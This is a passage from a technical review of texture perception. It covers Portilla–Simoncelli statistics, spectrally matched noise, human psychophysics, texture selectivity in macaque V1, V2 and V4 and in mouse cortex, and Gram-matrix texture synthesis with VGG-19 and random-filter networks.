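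x′ = x + λ∇φ(x), with λ chosen so that φ(x′) = c

where x is the image and ∇φ(x) is the direction in which a small change to the pixels alters φ fastest. For the variance, this simply means stretching or compressing the pixel values around their mean. Correcting one statistic disturbs others, which is why the program needs many rounds. In 2000 an image of 256 by 256 pixels took about 20 minutes.

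Such an image has 65,536 pixels, about 92 for every statistic, so many different images can match the same statistics. Images in the same texture family have their pebbles or threads in different places.

### Spectrally matched noise and the images in between

To make spectrally matched noise, a program takes the Fourier transform of a texture, which gives the strength and phase of every grating, and randomizes only the phases. The Fourier transform of a white-noise image is a convenient source of random phases because its phases already have the symmetry that a real-valued image requires.

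Noise is better made from a synthetic texture than from the photograph, because the Fourier transform treats opposite edges of an image as neighbours. If the left edge of a photograph is dark and the right edge bright, the transform contains a jump that does not exist in the scene, and the noise includes that jump's power. Portilla–Simoncelli textures join seamlessly at the edges, so they don't introduce this jump.

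Randomizing the phases preserves the mean, the variance and all 125 autocorrelations. The phase relations average out to nearly zero, and the pixel histogram approaches a bell curve, even if the original had only black and white pixels. The magnitude correlations change but do not vanish, because neighbouring filters overlap and respond partly to the same pixels. A neuron that prefers the texture to the noise could be responding to magnitude correlations, phase relations or the shape of the pixel histogram, and it is impossible to tell which from this comparison alone.

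Some experiments also need images between noise and texture, for example to find the weakest structure that an observer can detect. Cross-fading the two pictures doesn't work because the mixture no longer has the same spectrum as the originals. If a grating has strength a in both pictures and its phases differ by an angle d, an equal mixture has strength a·|cos(d/2)|, which can be anything from 0 to a. On average, the mixture loses half its power.

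One solution is to limit how far each phase can move. Random shifts of up to 10° leave the texture nearly intact, shifts of up to 180° produce full noise, and the spectrum stays the same throughout. Another is to run the synthesis with intermediate targets:

target = (1 − w) × noise statistics + w × texture statistics

A weight w of 0 gives noise and a weight of 1 gives the full texture, but an image whose statistics are halfway between the two may not look halfway between them to an observer. When Portilla and Simoncelli averaged the statistics of two textures, such as plaster and brick, they got a patchwork of the two instead of a new uniform material.

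### Which statistics people need

In *Using Computational Models to Study Texture Representations in the Human Visual System*, Balas (2005) turned the removal tests into an experiment. He used 12 textures, some nearly periodic and others "structured", with elements that do not repeat predictably. On each trial, three different patches appeared around the centre of gaze for 250 milliseconds. Two were real and one synthetic, or the reverse, and the observer had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would give 33% correct. If leaving out a group of statistics made the odd patch easier to find, observers must have noticed the loss.

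Eight observers saw textures synthesized with one group of statistics missing. Without the pixel statistics, they found the odd patch almost every time. Removing the magnitude correlations made structured textures significantly easier to spot but had only a weak effect on periodic ones. Removing the autocorrelations made little difference to structured textures and a small, non-significant difference to periodic ones. Removing the phase relations hardly mattered for either type.

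Another eight observers saw textures made with only the pixel statistics and at most one other group of statistics. For structured textures, adding the magnitude correlations worked about as well as using the full set. For periodic textures, adding either the magnitude correlations or the autocorrelations gave images of middling quality that were not significantly worse than those from the full set, but Balas thought the differences were large enough for scepticism. With so few observers, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two versions look the same.

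The result for phase seems to contradict the flattened surfaces in the original removal tests, but the viewing conditions differed greatly. Portilla and Simoncelli could inspect their images at leisure, while Balas's observers saw the patches for a quarter of a second, about 3.5 degrees from where they were looking. Phase relations may matter only when people look carefully.

Removing a group of statistics stops the program from matching them, but the remaining groups still constrain them to some extent. A small effect may therefore mean that the group was largely redundant with the others, not that people are insensitive to it.

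Even with the full set, nearly all the observers found the odd patch more often than chance, and they almost always spotted synthetic versions of typed text and coarse stone tiling.

### Changes of lighting and contrast

If people recognise textures by the Portilla–Simoncelli statistics alone, they should do as well with synthetic textures as with real ones, even when the task gets harder. Balas and Conlin (2015), in *Invariant texture perception is harder with synthetic textures*, tested this with 14 materials photographed under overhead light and under strong side light. They synthesized a match for each photograph. Observers saw a sample for 250 milliseconds and then chose which of two patches showed the same material, so guessing would be correct half the time.

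| Experiment | Lighting | Real textures | Synthetic textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | Same | 97% | 93% |
| Original task | Changed | 92% | 70% |
| Equal brightness and average spectrum | Changed | 83% | 65% |
| Different parts of each image, rotated 45° | Same | 96% | 89% |
| Different parts of each image, rotated 45° | Changed | 92% | 63% |

Observers scored 4 percentage points lower with synthetic patches than with real ones when the lighting stayed the same, and about 21 points lower when it changed. In the original task, the two real patches showed the same spot on the material, so people could have recognised an individual pebble or thread. They could not do this with synthetic patches when the lighting changed, because the program places the elements at random. The last experiment removed this advantage by taking the patches from different parts of each image, but the gap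 between real and synthetic patches grew to 29 points.

The last experiment is therefore the most convincing of the three. The statistics describe a material under one light well enough for people to recognise it, but they leave out something people use when the light changes. Balas and Conlin suggest that the visual system may also separate highlights from the surface, or use depth and local shape. Their experiments do not test these explanations, and a richer set of statistics might also capture what is missing.

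Reversing contrast polarity, as in a photographic negative, preserves every edge but swaps its light and dark sides. Balas (2012), in *Contrast Negation and Texture Synthesis Differentially Disrupt Natural Texture Appearance*, gave 13 observers unlimited time to find the odd one out among four patches, either one synthetic patch among three real ones or the reverse. Turning all four into negatives made this harder for pictures of fruit and vegetables, but had much less effect on pictures of abstract art. Some of the differences between a real texture and its synthetic match therefore depend on normal polarity, at least for familiar materials. These differences may include gloss and shading, since the abstract paintings had little of either.

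In a second experiment, 11 observers looked for the patch with the opposite polarity, and they did worse when all four patches were synthetic. The statistics do depend on polarity, since a negative reverses the sign of the skewness and of all 96 phase relations, though it leaves the autocorrelations and magnitude correlations unchanged. But Balas had equalized the pixel histograms, which removed the most obvious cue, and the drop shows that people normally use other cues to polarity that synthesis does not preserve. Performance on the abstract pictures was already so poor with real patches that the experiment provides little evidence about whether synthesis affects them less.

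### How good the match is

The Portilla–Simoncelli program is not guaranteed to reach an exact match, because its corrections are approximate and even exact ones could keep undoing each other. In practice, it came close for all of the hundreds of textures that Portilla and Simoncelli tried, although the statistics still wavered slightly at the end. Cropping adds further error because the program matches averages over the whole image, and the statistics can differ from one patch to the next. Experimenters who show cropped patches therefore need to measure the statistics of those patches.

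A subtler problem is that the Portilla–Simoncelli program may produce some matched images more often than others. The maximum-entropy textures of the previous section gave every permitted image the same chance, but this program moves each noise image to some nearby point in the matched set. If a network layer responds in the same way to 20 images from one family, the cause could be another property that the program tends to produce, rather than the 710 statistics. Zhu and colleagues designed their sampler to draw evenly from the set, but its basic version changes one pixel at a time and takes a long time to reach a clearly different image.

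If a synthetic image matches the statistics closely but still looks wrong, the statistics are almost certainly insufficient. An image that looks right is weaker evidence that they are sufficient, because another texture might still fail. Portilla and Simoncelli used artificial patterns to find such failures. In the synthetic images, straight bars at many orientations turned into curved segments, and ellipses failed to close. Patches of uniform grey acquired bright or dark outlines, because their edges were brighter on one side as often as on the other. These two kinds of edge have phases of 90° and −90°, which cancel in the average, so the statistics no longer distinguish an edge from a line.

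The autocorrelations are also limited in distance, reaching only three samples in any direction at each scale. Samples at coarse scales lie far apart in the original image, so the program can capture the broad layout of a repeating pattern, but it does not directly measure how fine details line up over long distances.

The loss is greatest for pictures that are not textures. Given a photograph of a face or a crowd, the program produces convincing local fragments in a disordered arrangement. All 710 values are averages over the whole image, so they do not record, for example, that an eye was above a mouth.

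## Matched textures shown to neurons in V1, V2 and V4, from 2013

In 2013 neuroscientists at New York University used Portilla–Simoncelli textures to find out what V2 adds to V1. They showed the textures to macaques and people, and found a difference between the two areas that simpler patterns had mostly not revealed.

### Texture against noise in single neurons

The New York group chose 15 black-and-white photographs and made a texture family from each, with 15 samples per family. They made a matching noise image from every sample by randomizing its phases, for a total of 450 images. They recorded 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2 in 13 anaesthetised macaques. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by 100 milliseconds of grey, and 20 repetitions of the whole set took half an hour. The images were 4 degrees across, about twice the width of a typical V2 receptive field and four times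 that of a V1 field.

The group compared neurons using the modulation index. A neuron that fires 12 spikes for texture and 8 for noise has an index of (12 − 8) / (12 + 8) = 0.2. A neuron that fires twice as much in both conditions, 24 and 16 spikes, has the same index. But background firing lowers the index, because it adds the same number of spikes to both conditions. Four extra spikes in each would lower the first neuron's index from 0.2 to 4/28, or about 0.14.

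The average index was close to 0 in V1 and clearly positive in V2. The preference for texture was statistically significant in 63% of V2 neurons and 15% of V1 neurons. Some families produced a larger difference on average, but the most effective family varied across V2 neurons. V1 showed a small preference for texture late in the response, which may reflect feedback from V2 or later areas.

The larger receptive fields of V2 do not explain the gap. Within each area, neurons with larger fields did not have higher indices, and when the researchers compared neurons with equally large fields, the difference between the areas shrank by only 9%. For some neurons, they also showed the images through a smaller opening that covered only the receptive field. This reduced the index in V2 but did not eliminate it, so part of the effect depends on the part of the image outside the receptive field.

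### The same textures in people

The group then scanned three people, two of them authors of the study, with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Nine-second blocks of texture alternated with blocks of noise in a ring around the centre of gaze, while the participants did a demanding memory task with digits at the centre. V2 responded more to texture than to noise in all three people. V1 showed a much weaker difference, significant in two of the three.

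In a separate test, three observers saw three patches for 600 milliseconds and picked the odd one out. The patches were noise and images partway between noise and texture, made by running the synthesis with intermediate targets. An observer who needs little of the higher-order structure to find the odd patch has high sensitivity. Sensitivity varied widely between texture families, so the researchers could ask whether the families that people detected most easily were also those that drove V2 most.

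The researchers repeated the comparison with 20 new families. They selected these from 494 families to cover the range of sensitivities, using about 300 hours of judgements from paid online participants. The table gives the correlations across families between human sensitivity and the modulation index.

| Families | Measurement | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 15 | Macaque neurons | 0.21 | 0.62 |
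| Original 15 | Human fMRI | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 17 of the new families | Macaque neurons | −0.25 | 0.74 |
| All 20 new families | Human fMRI | 0.49 | 0.77 |

All four correlations were significant for V2, but only the last was significant for V1. The second set is less independent than it looks because the researchers favoured texture families at the extremes of sensitivity, which tends to raise correlations. Its single-neuron figures also come from only 16 cells in V2 and 11 in V1. Still, the two areas differ in the same direction in every row.

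In the large online sample, a regression on the texture statistics explained 66% of the variance in people's sensitivity between families, or 60% for families left out of the fit. Correlations between filter magnitudes at different scales contributed most, followed by those between positions and between orientations. Skewness and kurtosis contributed almost nothing. Randomizing the phases also changes the pixel histogram, but this result makes that change a less likely explanation of the V2 preference. The evidence is indirect because the regression predicted what people saw, not how neurons responded.

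The result is compatible with Balas's finding that observers almost always spotted textures synthesized without the pixel statistics. A statistic can be essential for a convincing match and still explain little about why some texture families are easier to tell from noise than others.

Lieber, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies*, found that people's sensitivity also rises with the amount of fine detail they can see. They tested three observers with five texture families. The observers saw three images in quick succession and judged whether the middle one belonged with the first or the last. The researchers varied the available detail by blurring the images, changing their size or moving them away from the centre of gaze.

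This comes from the images themselves. A model observer that used only the information in the pictures showed nearly the same dependence, because fine detail contains more of the structure that separates texture from noise. People used that information about equally well at every scale, up to the limit of their acuity. An experimenter who shows a texture too small or too far from the centre of gaze may therefore find low sensitivity only because the useful detail is invisible.

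### Selectivity and tolerance from one set of images

A neuron that responds more strongly to texture than to noise is sensitive to higher-order statistics, but it may not distinguish bark from gravel or respond the same way to two different samples of bark. *Selectivity and tolerance for visual texture in macaque V2* (Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) tested for both properties in the 2013 recordings, using only the responses to the 225 texture images.

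They split the variance of each neuron's responses into differences between families, between samples of the same family, and between repetitions of the same image. Suppose a neuron fires 4, 10 and 16 spikes for three samples of bark, and 6, 12 and 18 for three samples of gravel. Most of its variation is between samples, so it is hard to tell the material from its response. A neuron that fires 5, 6 and 7 spikes for the bark and 13, 14 and 15 for the gravel varies mainly between families.

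The ratio of between-family to between-sample variance averaged 0.4 in V1 and 0.63 in V2. It was above 1 in 16% of V1 neurons and 29% of V2 neurons, so even in V2 most neurons' responses varied more between samples than between families. Part of the variation between samples comes from the experiment itself, because the samples have identical statistics only when averaged over the whole image, and most neurons' receptive fields covered only part of it. Neurons with larger receptive fields, which average over more of the image, did have higher ratios, but conventional receptive-field properties explained only 28% of the variation in the ratio in V1 and 42% in V2.

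Ziemba and colleagues next gave a decoder two tasks. In the first, it had to identify which of 15 samples from one family the animal had seen. In the second, it had to identify the family of samples it had not been trained on. Chance accuracy was 1 in 15 for both tasks. With 1 to 100 neurons, the decoder identified samples more accurately from V1 responses and families more accurately from V2 responses.

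Clearer recordings are unlikely to explain V2's advantage on one task, because they should have helped it on both. V2 neurons also fired less than V1 neurons, at an average of 8.3 impulses per second compared with 13.6, and the images explained less of their variance. The opposite results on the two tasks would be expected if V2 gives up some information about the position of individual features and makes the texture's statistics easier to read out. Removing simple cells and matching receptive-field sizes narrowed the gap between the areas without closing it. The researchers recorded the neurons individually, so the decoder could not account for fluctuations that neurons share when active together.

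V2's advantage over V1 came mostly from higher-order statistics. The researchers measured how well each area could separate the two families in each of the 105 possible pairs. Differences in the power spectrum predicted V1's performance well (r = 0.70) and V2's almost as well (r = 0.59), but hardly predicted how much better V2 did than V1 (r = 0.22). Differences in higher-order statistics predicted that advantage better (r = 0.61). V1 can therefore already do much of what V2 does with these textures, because most pairs also differ in their spectra.

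In their 2024 study of awake monkeys, Ziemba and colleagues removed that cue by making five pairs of texture families that looked different but had exactly the same power spectrum within each pair. V2 neurons separated the two families in a pair better than V1 neurons did. V2 neurons with a larger modulation index, whether positive or negative, tended to separate them better (r = 0.55), but V1 neurons showed no such relationship. This connects the comparison of texture with noise to a task closer to everyday vision, distinguishing one material from another.

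### Searching for preferred textures in V4

Fifteen families are a tiny sample of the possible textures, and a neuron's preferred texture may not be among them. In *Image statistics underlying natural texture selectivity of neurons in macaque V4*, Okazawa, Tajima and Komatsu (2014) recorded a neuron's responses to each batch of textures, then synthesized the next batch with statistics close to those of the images that had evoked the strongest responses. This let them search a large space of textures in the limited time available to record from one cell.

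They then fitted a model that predicted each neuron's response from a weighted combination of the texture statistics. For many V4 neurons, the model needed only a few higher-order statistics, which differed from neuron to neuron. Together, the neurons' responses could account for how well people tell textures apart. A drawback of the search is that it collects most of its data near a neuron's preferred textures. The statistics also vary together in natural textures, so one may have a large weight only because it is correlated with another that affects the neuron's response.

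In a 2017 study, the same three researchers applied the search to V2 and V4. Neurons in the two areas responded to broadly similar statistics, but those in V4 were slightly more sensitive to the higher-order ones. Replacing textures with spectrally matched noise also reduced responses more in V4 than in V2. These results suggest a gradual change from V2 to V4, unlike the much clearer step from V1 to V2 in the 2013 recordings.

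In *Processing of visual statistics of naturalistic videos in macaque visual areas*, Hatanaka, Inagaki and colleagues (2022) tested whether the Portilla–Simoncelli statistics also predict responses to natural scenes, which are not uniform like synthetic textures. They showed macaques naturalistic videos and recorded responses with two-photon calcium imaging, a microscope technique that follows the activity of many neurons at once. The statistics predicted the responses of some of the neurons. In V1 the outputs of single filters contributed most to the predictions, while in V4 higher-order statistics such as correlations across scales became more important. Correlations across scales were also the best predictor of human sensitivity in the 2013 study.

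Many V4 neurons are selective for the curvature of an object's outline, which a texture-matched image does not preserve. Kim et al. (2019) tested the same V4 neurons with shapes and with texture patches, and found a continuum from neurons tuned mainly for shape to neurons tuned mainly for texture. Most were in between, and in these the two kinds of tuning were largely independent, so a neuron's preferred shape did not depend much on the texture. Tuning for texture also appeared about 30 milliseconds later than tuning for shape. A population average over V4 therefore mixes neurons that texture statistics describe well with neurons tuned mainly for shape, which those statistics leave out. Researchers have since used partly scrambled photographs to test how far V4 responses depend on the arrangement of features.

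### Could the effect be gain?

V2 neurons fire more for texture, but they might not represent it. Texture might only increase the gain, multiplying the responses of all neurons by the same factor, much as an increase in contrast would. A later area could then not use the increase in V2's firing to distinguish natural structure from higher contrast.

The modulation index rules out one version of this objection. If V2 neurons simply responded more strongly than V1 neurons to every image by the same factor, that factor would cancel in the index, as it does for the neurons that fire 12 and 8 spikes or 24 and 16. But the index cannot rule out a gain that is higher for texture than for noise. To test this, an experimenter has to vary contrast and texture together.

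In *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex*, Lee, Majaj and colleagues (2025) showed two awake monkeys matched textures from five families at seven levels of contrast. They recorded the combined activity of small groups of neurons at 58 sites in V1, 120 in V2 and 108 in V4. They measured the separation between responses as d′, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

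| Measurement | V1 | V2 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average site, texture against noise at full contrast (d′) | −0.07 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Contrast needed for half the maximum response, noise | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.039 |
| Contrast needed for half the maximum response, texture | 0.065 | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| 32 sites, texture against noise of higher contrast (d′) | 0.12 | 0.45 | 1.6 |

The middle rows give the sceptic some support. In V2 and V4, responses reached half the maximum at a lower contrast for texture than for noise, so in this respect natural structure acts like extra contrast. On average, V2 sites responded more to high-contrast noise than to lower-contrast texture. Someone judging only by average activity would mistake the noise for texture, but people can easily tell them apart.

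The last row shows what a weighted sum of many sites can achieve. For example, if raising the contrast adds one spike at each of two sites, and natural structure adds one spike at only the first, then subtracting the second response from the first cancels the effect of contrast and keeps the effect of texture. If natural structure added one spike at both sites, the subtraction would cancel that effect too, so the sites have to differ in how strongly texture affects them.

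Lee and colleagues removed the effect of contrast in a similar way, by excluding from the texture decoder the direction in which contrast changed the population's response. V4 could then distinguish texture from noise even when the noise had higher contrast. V2 could do so only weakly, and V1 hardly at all. In every area, the best predictor of how well a group of sites distinguished the two was how much the sites varied in their selectivity for texture. A single gain factor shared by all neurons cannot produce this result, so the objection fails for V4. It still partly applies to V2, where the separation was small.

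The difference between V2 and V4 may also depend on the images. Lee and colleagues found a larger difference than in their earlier recordings from the same animals. They suspect this was because they used coarser textures this time, with spatial frequencies 2.7 times lower, but they have not tested this.

### Attention, anaesthesia and behaviour

Attention is unlikely to explain the 2013 results, because the monkeys were anaesthetised and the people in the scanner were occupied with the digits at the centre of the screen. However, anaesthesia alters cortical activity and might have created or exaggerated the difference between the areas.

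The 2024 recordings from awake monkeys show that the difference persists without anaesthesia but is smaller. Ziemba and colleagues used the five families with the largest average index in V2 in 2013. For these families, the average in V2 was 0.22 under anaesthesia and 0.09 in the awake animals. In V1 it was 0.03 under anaesthesia and 0.01 in the awake animals. Some of the drop in V2 may be regression to the mean. Families chosen for their high scores will usually score lower the next time, because luck contributed to the first result.

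Under anaesthesia, V2 neurons favoured texture from the start of the response. In the awake monkeys, the first burst of spikes was about equally strong for texture and noise, and selectivity for texture peaked 20 to 30 milliseconds later than selectivity for orientation. The delay suggests that V2 does not get its preference for texture simply by filtering the first signals from V1.

The awake monkeys were also judging the textures, so the neurons could be compared directly with behaviour. V2 neurons that preferred texture came closest to the monkeys' own sensitivity, typically falling short by a factor of about 7, compared with 17 for those that preferred noise. The comparison puts the neurons at a disadvantage because the textures were not tailored to each one. When experimenters adjust an orientation task to suit the V1 neuron they are recording, the neuron is often about as sensitive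 as the animal, but nobody yet knows the range of textures well enough to make the same adjustment.

The link between firing and choice also changed with the task. In the monkey whose V1 and V2 activity predicted its choices about ambiguous textures, the correlation had been reversed when it judged the orientation of gratings. Neurons had tended to fire less before the monkey chose the orientation they preferred. Ziemba and colleagues conclude that such correlations do not reliably show that an area contributes to a decision.

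### Where the preference in V2 comes from

V2 could compute its preference for texture from the signals it receives from V1, or it could get some of it from neighbouring neurons and later areas. *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* supports the first possibility. Its model V2 cells only add up the inputs from V1 neurons that anatomical tracing had linked to V2, and this was enough to produce sensitivity to texture in a test with 97 texture families. This shows that feedforward connections could produce the sensitivity, but not that they account for all of it in a living animal.

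Experiments with images of different sizes suggest that a wider network contributes to V2's preference for texture. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* reports that most V2 neurons had only a modest preference for texture when the patch was small. The preference grew as the patch extended beyond the receptive field, partly because noise in the surroundings suppressed the neurons more than texture did. Some of the V2 effect is therefore a kind of gain control that depends on higher-order statistics. The preference for large textures also took time to develop, as one would expect if it relied on connections within V2 or on feedback.

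High-resolution imaging of people has added an argument for feedback. Human V2 contains stripes specialized for colour or depth, but *Mesoscale functional organization and connectivity of color, disparity, and naturalistic texture* found no clear stripes for texture there, while it did find organized patches for texture in V4. The researchers take this as a sign that V2 gets its texture selectivity largely from later areas. That doesn't necessarily follow, because neurons that compute the same property do not have to sit together, and the researchers acknowledge that V2 may contain modules too small for their method to detect.

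### Texture in the mouse cortex

Neural circuits are easier to trace and manipulate in mice, but this is useful here only if the mouse visual system treats texture in a similar way. *Efficient coding of natural images in the mouse visual cortex* (2024) reports that mice can learn to distinguish textures from spectrally matched noise, and one texture from another. Neurons in the lateromedial area, a secondary visual area that receives signals from V1, were more selective for texture than neurons in V1.

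The responses to samples of one texture also formed a tighter group in the lateromedial area than in V1, which made the texture easier to decode. The mice generally found it easier to distinguish two textures whose response groups were further apart, and the statistics of those textures differed more. The results resemble those from macaque V1 and V2, although mouse vision is much coarser. They make it possible to look for a circuit by switching off particular connections while an animal judges textures, but they do not establish that mice and macaques use the same one.

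## Matching statistics inside a trained network, from 2015

The recordings from V2 and V4 relied on statistics that Portilla and Simoncelli had chosen by trial and error. A trained network is another source of filters, because each layer is a large bank of them. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) used VGG-19, a network with 16 convolutional layers that was trained to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. They matched only one kind of statistic, which measures how strongly two feature maps are active at the same positions. The resulting textures looked better than Portilla and Simoncelli's. By matching only some layers, Gatys and colleagues could also see what each stage of the network adds.

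### The Gram matrix

Take a layer with N feature maps, each with M positions, and let Fᵢₘ be the activation of map i at position m. The layer's Gram matrix has one entry for every pair of maps:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₘ Fᵢₘ Fⱼₘ

Suppose a layer has two maps and three positions, with F₁ = (1, 0, 2) and F₂ = (0, 1, 1). Then G₁₂ = 1×0 + 0×1 + 2×1 = 2. Multiplying each map by itself and summing in the same way gives G₁₁ = 5 and G₂₂ = 2.

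Reversing the positions in both maps gives (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and all the sums stay the same. Reordering only F₂ to (1, 1, 0) also leaves G₁₁ and G₂₂ unchanged, but G₁₂ falls to 1 because the second feature is now absent where the first is strongest. The Gram matrix therefore records which features occur together, but not where.

The statistics taken from VGG-19 still retain a little information about position. One source photograph had a yellow box near its bottom left corner, and the box appeared near the same corner in the synthetic images. Gatys and colleagues traced this to the zeros that the network adds around each map before filtering it. These zeros make some maps active only along the edges of the image, so the products of those maps with others record which features lie near an edge.

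### From noise to a matched image

The program runs the photograph through the network and stores its Gram matrices. It then runs white noise through the same network and measures the mismatch in each layer l:

Eₗ = Σᵢⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − Ĝᵢⱼ)² / (4N²M²)

Here Ĝ is the Gram matrix of the noise image, and N and M are the numbers of maps and positions in that layer. In the example, reordering F₂ changes G₁₂ and G₂₁ by 1 each, so the mismatch is 2 / (4 × 4 × 9), or 1/72. The total loss adds up the layers:

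L = Σₗ wₗEₗ

The weight wₗ is 1 for the layers that the researchers want to match and 0 for the rest.

Backpropagation, the calculation also used to train networks, gives the effect of every pixel on L. The program then changes the pixels in the direction that lowers L, while the network's weights stay fixed. In the example, G₁₂ is too small, so the program changes the pixels to raise both maps at position 1, the only place where both are active. Raising F₂ at position 3 would help more, but rectification has set it to zero there, so a small change to the pixels has no effect on it. The increase at position 1 also pushes G₁₁ and G₂₂ above their targets, which later steps have to correct.

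Portilla and Simoncelli's method needed a separate correction for each group of statistics. Matching statistics inside a trained network uses a single gradient for all of them, so a researcher can add layers or swap the network without redesigning the program.

### The number of statistics

Because Gᵢⱼ equals Gⱼᵢ, a layer with N maps has N(N + 1)/2 different entries. The table shows five layers of VGG-19.

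| Layer | Feature maps | Width of receptive field (pixels) | Different Gram entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 64 | 3 | 2,080 |
| First pooling | 64 | 6 | 2,080 |
| Second pooling | 128 | 16 | 8,256 |
| Third pooling | 256 | 52 | 32,896 |
| Fourth pooling | 512 | 124 | 131,328 |

These five layers have about 177,000 statistics. Including every layer up to the fourth pooling layer brings the total to about 852,000. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so the full model has more than four statistics for every image value. The greyscale Portilla–Simoncelli model has about 92 pixels for every statistic.

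Most of the 852,000 statistics are redundant. Gatys and colleagues found that the five layers in the table gave almost the same quality as the full set. They then reduced each of the five to the 64 combinations of feature maps that varied most, which left about 10,000 statistics and had little effect on how the textures looked. Even matching only the 1,024 average activations of the maps, without any products, produced interesting textures.

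### What each layer adds

When Gatys and colleagues matched statistics from only the first convolutional layer, the images had little structure and looked much like spectrally matched noise. Matching each further layer added larger structures. When they matched all layers up to the fourth pooling layer, the synthetic textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals, and matching deeper layers did not improve them. The method failed mainly on regular, man-made patterns such as brick walls.

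The researchers also ran the program on a photograph of an ordinary scene. Like the Portilla–Simoncelli program, it kept local fragments and scrambled their arrangement, but the fragments were larger when the match included deeper layers, because those layers have larger receptive fields. Although the Gram matrix discards a feature's position in its map, a feature in the fourth pooling layer can itself be an arrangement of parts that spans up to 124 pixels.

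Texture quality also depends on the network. A close relative of AlexNet produced worse textures, with a faint grid over them. Gatys and colleagues attributed this to the network's larger receptive fields and the larger steps between its filter positions.

They then asked how much a Gram matrix reveals about the object in a photograph. For each pooling layer, they trained a linear classifier to name the object from the layer's Gram matrix alone. Accuracy rose from layer to layer. At the fifth and last pooling layer, the correct class was among the classifier's top five guesses for 87.7% of the test photographs, compared with 88.6% for the complete network.

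Gatys and colleagues concluded that object class can be read out from VGG-19 without knowing where in the feature maps the activity lies. This does not establish that the network recognises objects by their texture. Receptive fields in the fifth pooling layer are 268 pixels wide and the photographs were 224 pixels wide, so a single unit there can respond to the shape of a whole object, and its response still contributes to the Gram matrix after positions are discarded. The classifier also received 131,328 products as input, compared with 25,088 activations in the layer itself. The result concerns only decoding, so the network's own decision may depend on something else.

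### Whether people can tell the difference

Gatys and colleagues judged their textures by eye. Wallis, Funke and colleagues tested them on observers, using 12 natural textures, in *A parametric texture model based on deep convolutional features closely matches texture appearance for humans* (2017). As in Balas's experiment, observers looked for the odd one out of three patches. In one condition, the patches appeared briefly, a little away from the centre of gaze. In the other, observers could move their eyes and inspect each patch.

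With brief presentation, observers could not tell the VGG-19 textures from the originals for 10 of the 12 materials. The much smaller Portilla–Simoncelli model did slightly better, with 11. When observers could look directly at the patches, the count fell to 9 for VGG-19 and to 4 for Portilla–Simoncelli.

In the brief condition, the two models differ by only one texture (10 versus 11), which is no reason to prefer either. The gap is much larger under inspection, so Portilla–Simoncelli statistics evidently leave out details that people notice only when they look straight at a texture. Balas's observers detected synthetic Portilla–Simoncelli patches in similar conditions, so the exact counts probably depend on which textures a study includes and how many trials it runs.

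The number of matched layers mattered as well. The 9 successes under inspection came from models that matched more than three layers.

Two of the three materials that the VGG-19 model failed to match were strongly periodic. A Gram matrix does not directly record how bricks line up when they are farther apart than the width of a receptive field. The power spectrum does, because it contains the pairwise correlations at every distance. *Texture Synthesis Through Convolutional Neural Networks and Spectrum Constraints* (2016) had already combined the two by adding a spectrum term to the loss. When Wallis and colleagues did the same, observers could no longer tell the synthetic images from the originals for two of the three materials. None of the models produced a convincing match for the last of the twelve textures.

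The method works less well for scenes than for textures. In an earlier experiment, *Seeking summary statistics that match peripheral visual appearance* (Wallis, Ecker and colleagues, 2016) tested photographs of textures and scenes at 1.5 to 10 degrees from the centre of gaze. Matching deeper layers made synthetic textures steadily harder to detect. Observers detected synthetic scenes almost perfectly until the match included the highest layers, and even then they stayed above chance. Performance depended far more on the individual photograph than on its distance from the centre of gaze.

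### Textures from untrained filters

Gatys and colleagues also tried to synthesize textures using VGG-19 with random weights. This failed, and they concluded that the learned filters were crucial. If so, the quality of a synthesized texture would be evidence about what the network had learned.

A year later, Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel, Gatys and Bethge (2016) overturned this in *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*. They used a single convolutional layer with rectification but no pooling or training. Their first version had 363 random filters, each 11 pixels wide. A better version had 1,024 filters in eight sizes, from 3 to 55 pixels, which gives 524,800 statistics. They judged textures from single random layers better than those of Portilla and Simoncelli. The version with eight sizes often rivalled VGG-19 and sometimes beat it, especially on brick walls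 and grids. Random filters also did as well as or better than filters derived from patches of natural photographs.

They suspect the earlier failure came from the optimizer, which stops when improvements in the loss become very small. To prevent this, they multiplied the loss by 10 million.

Rectification helps explain how one random layer can be enough. Without it, the Gram matrix of a greyscale image would depend only on pairwise correlations, like the squared filter outputs that failed to separate the even and odd dot textures. Synthesis would then produce little more than spectrally matched noise, however many filters the layer had. Neighbouring filters also overlap, so each constrains the next, and synthesis can preserve structures much larger than a single filter.

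Ustyuzhaninov et al. (2017), in *What Does It Take to Generate Natural Textures?*, concluded that synthesis does not require depth, pooling or training. A good texture from VGG-19 therefore shows that the network's Gram matrices constrain an image tightly, but not that training was responsible.

However, a set of statistics that fixed every pixel would reproduce any texture perfectly and explain nothing about it. The random-filter textures tend toward this problem. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues report that they vary less from sample to sample than VGG-19 textures, and that deeper random networks sometimes reproduced the original photograph exactly. With more statistics than pixels, the original may be the only image of its size that matches all of them. The samples still differ because the program stops at an approximate match, so the optimizer's settings become part of the texture model.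 An experimenter who uses such images should check how much they differ from the photograph as well as how good they look.

The comparison also revealed a problem with the VGG-19 textures. For grids, the images made with random filters had a lower VGG-19 loss than the images made by minimizing that loss, so the optimizer had evidently got stuck. A poor synthetic texture may therefore result from a poor search even when the statistics are adequate, which could partly explain VGG-19's trouble with periodic patterns.

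Gram matrices from an untrained network can even be used to distinguish textures. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues cut ten patches from each of ten textures and compared their Gram matrices. Patches of the same texture were closer together than patches of different textures, and the separation was about as clear with random filters as with VGG-19. To learn what training contributes, researchers need a comparison in which trained and untrained networks differ, and mixing textures provided one.

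### Keeping the mean apart from the spread

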